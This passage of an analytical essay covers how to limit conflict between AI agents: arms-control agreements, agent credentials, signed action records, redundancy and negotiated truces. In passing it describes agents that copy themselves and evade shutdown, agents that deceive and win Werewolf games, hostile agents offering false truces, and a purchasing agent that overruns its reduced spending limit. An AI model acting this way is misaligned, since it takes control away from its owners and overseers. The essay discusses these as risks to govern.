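An accident also does less harm if the parties have already agreed how to report one. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which their navies notified each other of some activities and shared information. Horowitz credits it with a mild reduction in the risk of accidental conflict and proposes a similar *autonomous incidents agreement* for military systems that use AI. The new agreement was still only a proposal in spring 2026. It is attractive mainly because other governments can't easily tell a software failure from an ordered action,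 and may not believe an explanation given in the middle of a crisis. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, none of the models tried to explain an accident.

Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime. Governments would have to decide how much to reveal, since information that makes a rival's system safer may also make it more effective.

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Horowitz notes that France and Britain have made similar commitments. These commitments keep people in charge where a mistake would be worst, but nuclear forces were already the least likely setting for a machine-speed cascade. They also do not cover the conventional and cyber fighting that could lead leaders to a nuclear decision. Horowitz adds that countries less sure of their ability to retaliate may be less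 willing to make such commitments.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department published in February 2023, has wider support, with sixty countries endorsing it by spring 2026. Horowitz regards it as a start on shared norms, but it does not provide for a common halt.

Support for a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has shrunk. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed 20 non-binding principles, according to a Reuters report in *Dawn*. The principles affirm human responsibility for AI weapons and encourage clear chains of command and thorough testing. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) later listed 45 endorsing states, compared with more than 60 for the previous summit's document. Neither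 the United States nor China endorsed the new one, according to RSIS (2026).

In November 2026, when binding rules on autonomous weapons seemed closer, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, met in Geneva and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal force they left open. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a tally by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, shows how broad the support for binding rules was. But the conference decides by consensus, and *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the supporters gave up one phrase after another through the last night. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" or a reference to prohibitions.

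*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that states aim to develop the new rules within two years. Løvold, who favours a treaty, notes that Russia and the United States can each still veto anything binding. Even a strong text would concern weapons that find and attack targets, so it would probably not apply to a port's network agent.

### Holders that no agreement reaches

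Governments can regulate companies, which don't sign arms treaties, and developers can cooperate before any law requires it. SIPRI suggests neutral environments where agents from different developers could be tested together, with bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, helping to coordinate them. Such a test might have revealed that the port's agent would mistake the shipping company's routine checks for an attack. SIPRI also proposes a "social contract" of norms for how agents behave toward one another.

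Armed groups and criminals are harder to restrain, especially if they use open-weight models. A company that sells access to its model can stop a customer's agents within seconds by closing the account. Nobody can do this to a model that runs on the user's own computers, and a gang will ignore restrictions in the model's licence. Reid and colleagues also consider an agent that can copy itself, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. Once copies had spread across an open network, no one would have the authority or the means to stop them all, not even the person who released the first.

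Other holders can still refuse to deal with such an agent. The port could require visiting agents to show a digital credential that names an accountable owner, and limit those without one to slow access to public information. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, recommend that an agent's permissions be open to review and withdrawal as its behaviour changes. A gang that hoped to set the port and the shipping company against each other could still attack the port, but it would find it harder to pass its agent off as the company's.

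This depends on credentials that people trust. Commercial platforms can issue them to their own agents, but someone who runs an open-weight model at home has no obvious issuer. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by giving away the certificates that secure their connections. No organisation does this for agents. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult, because the issuer can't notify everyone who might check it. Credentials that expire quickly avoid this problem but work badly for agents that run for months.

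One person can also run many agents. Security researchers who studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly 90 agents per person. A system that bases trust or halting decisions on the number of agents would be easy to manipulate, so each credential must be traceable to an owner.

### Making a first strike less useful

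A holder can reduce the pressure to strike first without an agreement with anyone else. In the earlier example, backups had the largest effect, raising the strike threshold from one third to four fifths. Spreading agents over several sites can help in the same way. If an attacker has an 80% chance of disabling any one site, it has only a 51% chance of disabling all three of a holder's sites, if its attempts succeed or fail independently. If one flaw in a shared model exposes all three, the chance rises back to 80%. A holder with three data centres and one model may therefore be much less secure than it believes, and running a different model at one site could protect it more than adding a fourth data centre.

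Fast patching reduces the number of flaws that attackers can use, but announcing an update in advance tells intruders how long they have to act, as happened with the shipping company's Friday update. Installing patches automatically and without notice, as soon as they are ready, leaves intruders less time to use a flaw once they know it will be fixed.

Better attribution makes an attack riskier because retaliation is more likely to reach the attacker. Reid and colleagues describe a shared record in which each organisation uses a cryptographic key to sign entries for its own agents' actions, and nobody can alter the entries unnoticed. Tang and Saadé would also record what the owner had authorised, so that investigators could trace how authority passed from one agent to another.

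With such a record, the engineers at the port and the shipping company would not each have concluded that the other side had moved first. A signature proves only that an organisation stands by an entry, not that the action took place, and a gang will not sign anything. But the record could still clear many of the innocent suspects. Because this would happen after the exchange was over, it would help prevent retaliation the next morning but would not affect the first nine seconds.

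### Agents that negotiate

Two agents could agree to stop fighting before anyone could wake a manager. In Anthropic's experiment, copies of its most capable model nearly always reached a truce, but they were on the same side. Rival agents would have to be sure that they meant the same thing. Reid and colleagues suggest that the parties define important terms in advance and that each agent write down its understanding of a deal before committing to it. If the port's agent took "restore access" to mean the cargo lists and the company's agent took it to mean the whole network, they would discover the difference before it caused another quarrel.

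Deception is a greater danger. Reid and colleagues cite tests based on the party game Werewolf, in which a few players lie about who they are and the rest try to expose them. Agents in the lying role won 70% of the games, whereas competent people win about half the time in that role. A hostile agent might offer a truce to gain time, or pose as a mediator. More capable agents also negotiate better terms, so the owner of a weaker agent may refuse to honor the bad deal it made.

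Reid and colleagues give an everyday example of how an agent can exceed its authority. A company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on computer hardware, then realises during several days of bargaining that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes the deal above the new limit. The seller may already have shipped the goods. For cases like this, Reid and colleagues propose a clearance period in which owners can cancel a deal before it takes effect.

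A clearance period would not suit a ceasefire, because the fighting would continue while the owners slept. The port and the shipping company could instead authorise their agents in advance to agree to a short truce, perhaps an hour long, that limits them to defence. A longer truce would need a person's approval. An owner might still back out of a truce, and the law may offer little remedy. Tang and Saadé find that existing contract and agency law gives only partial guidance on harm that autonomous agents cause.

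Faster negotiation also cannot solve the problem Fearon identified, in which attacking first is too advantageous for any bargain to hold. Agents can help more when both owners would keep a deal but misunderstand each other, as the port and the shipping company did. They can also reduce the temptation to cheat by dividing the deal into small steps. If the two sides take turns restoring ten connections one at a time, a side that stops cooperating gains only one connection, because the other side keeps the rest closed.
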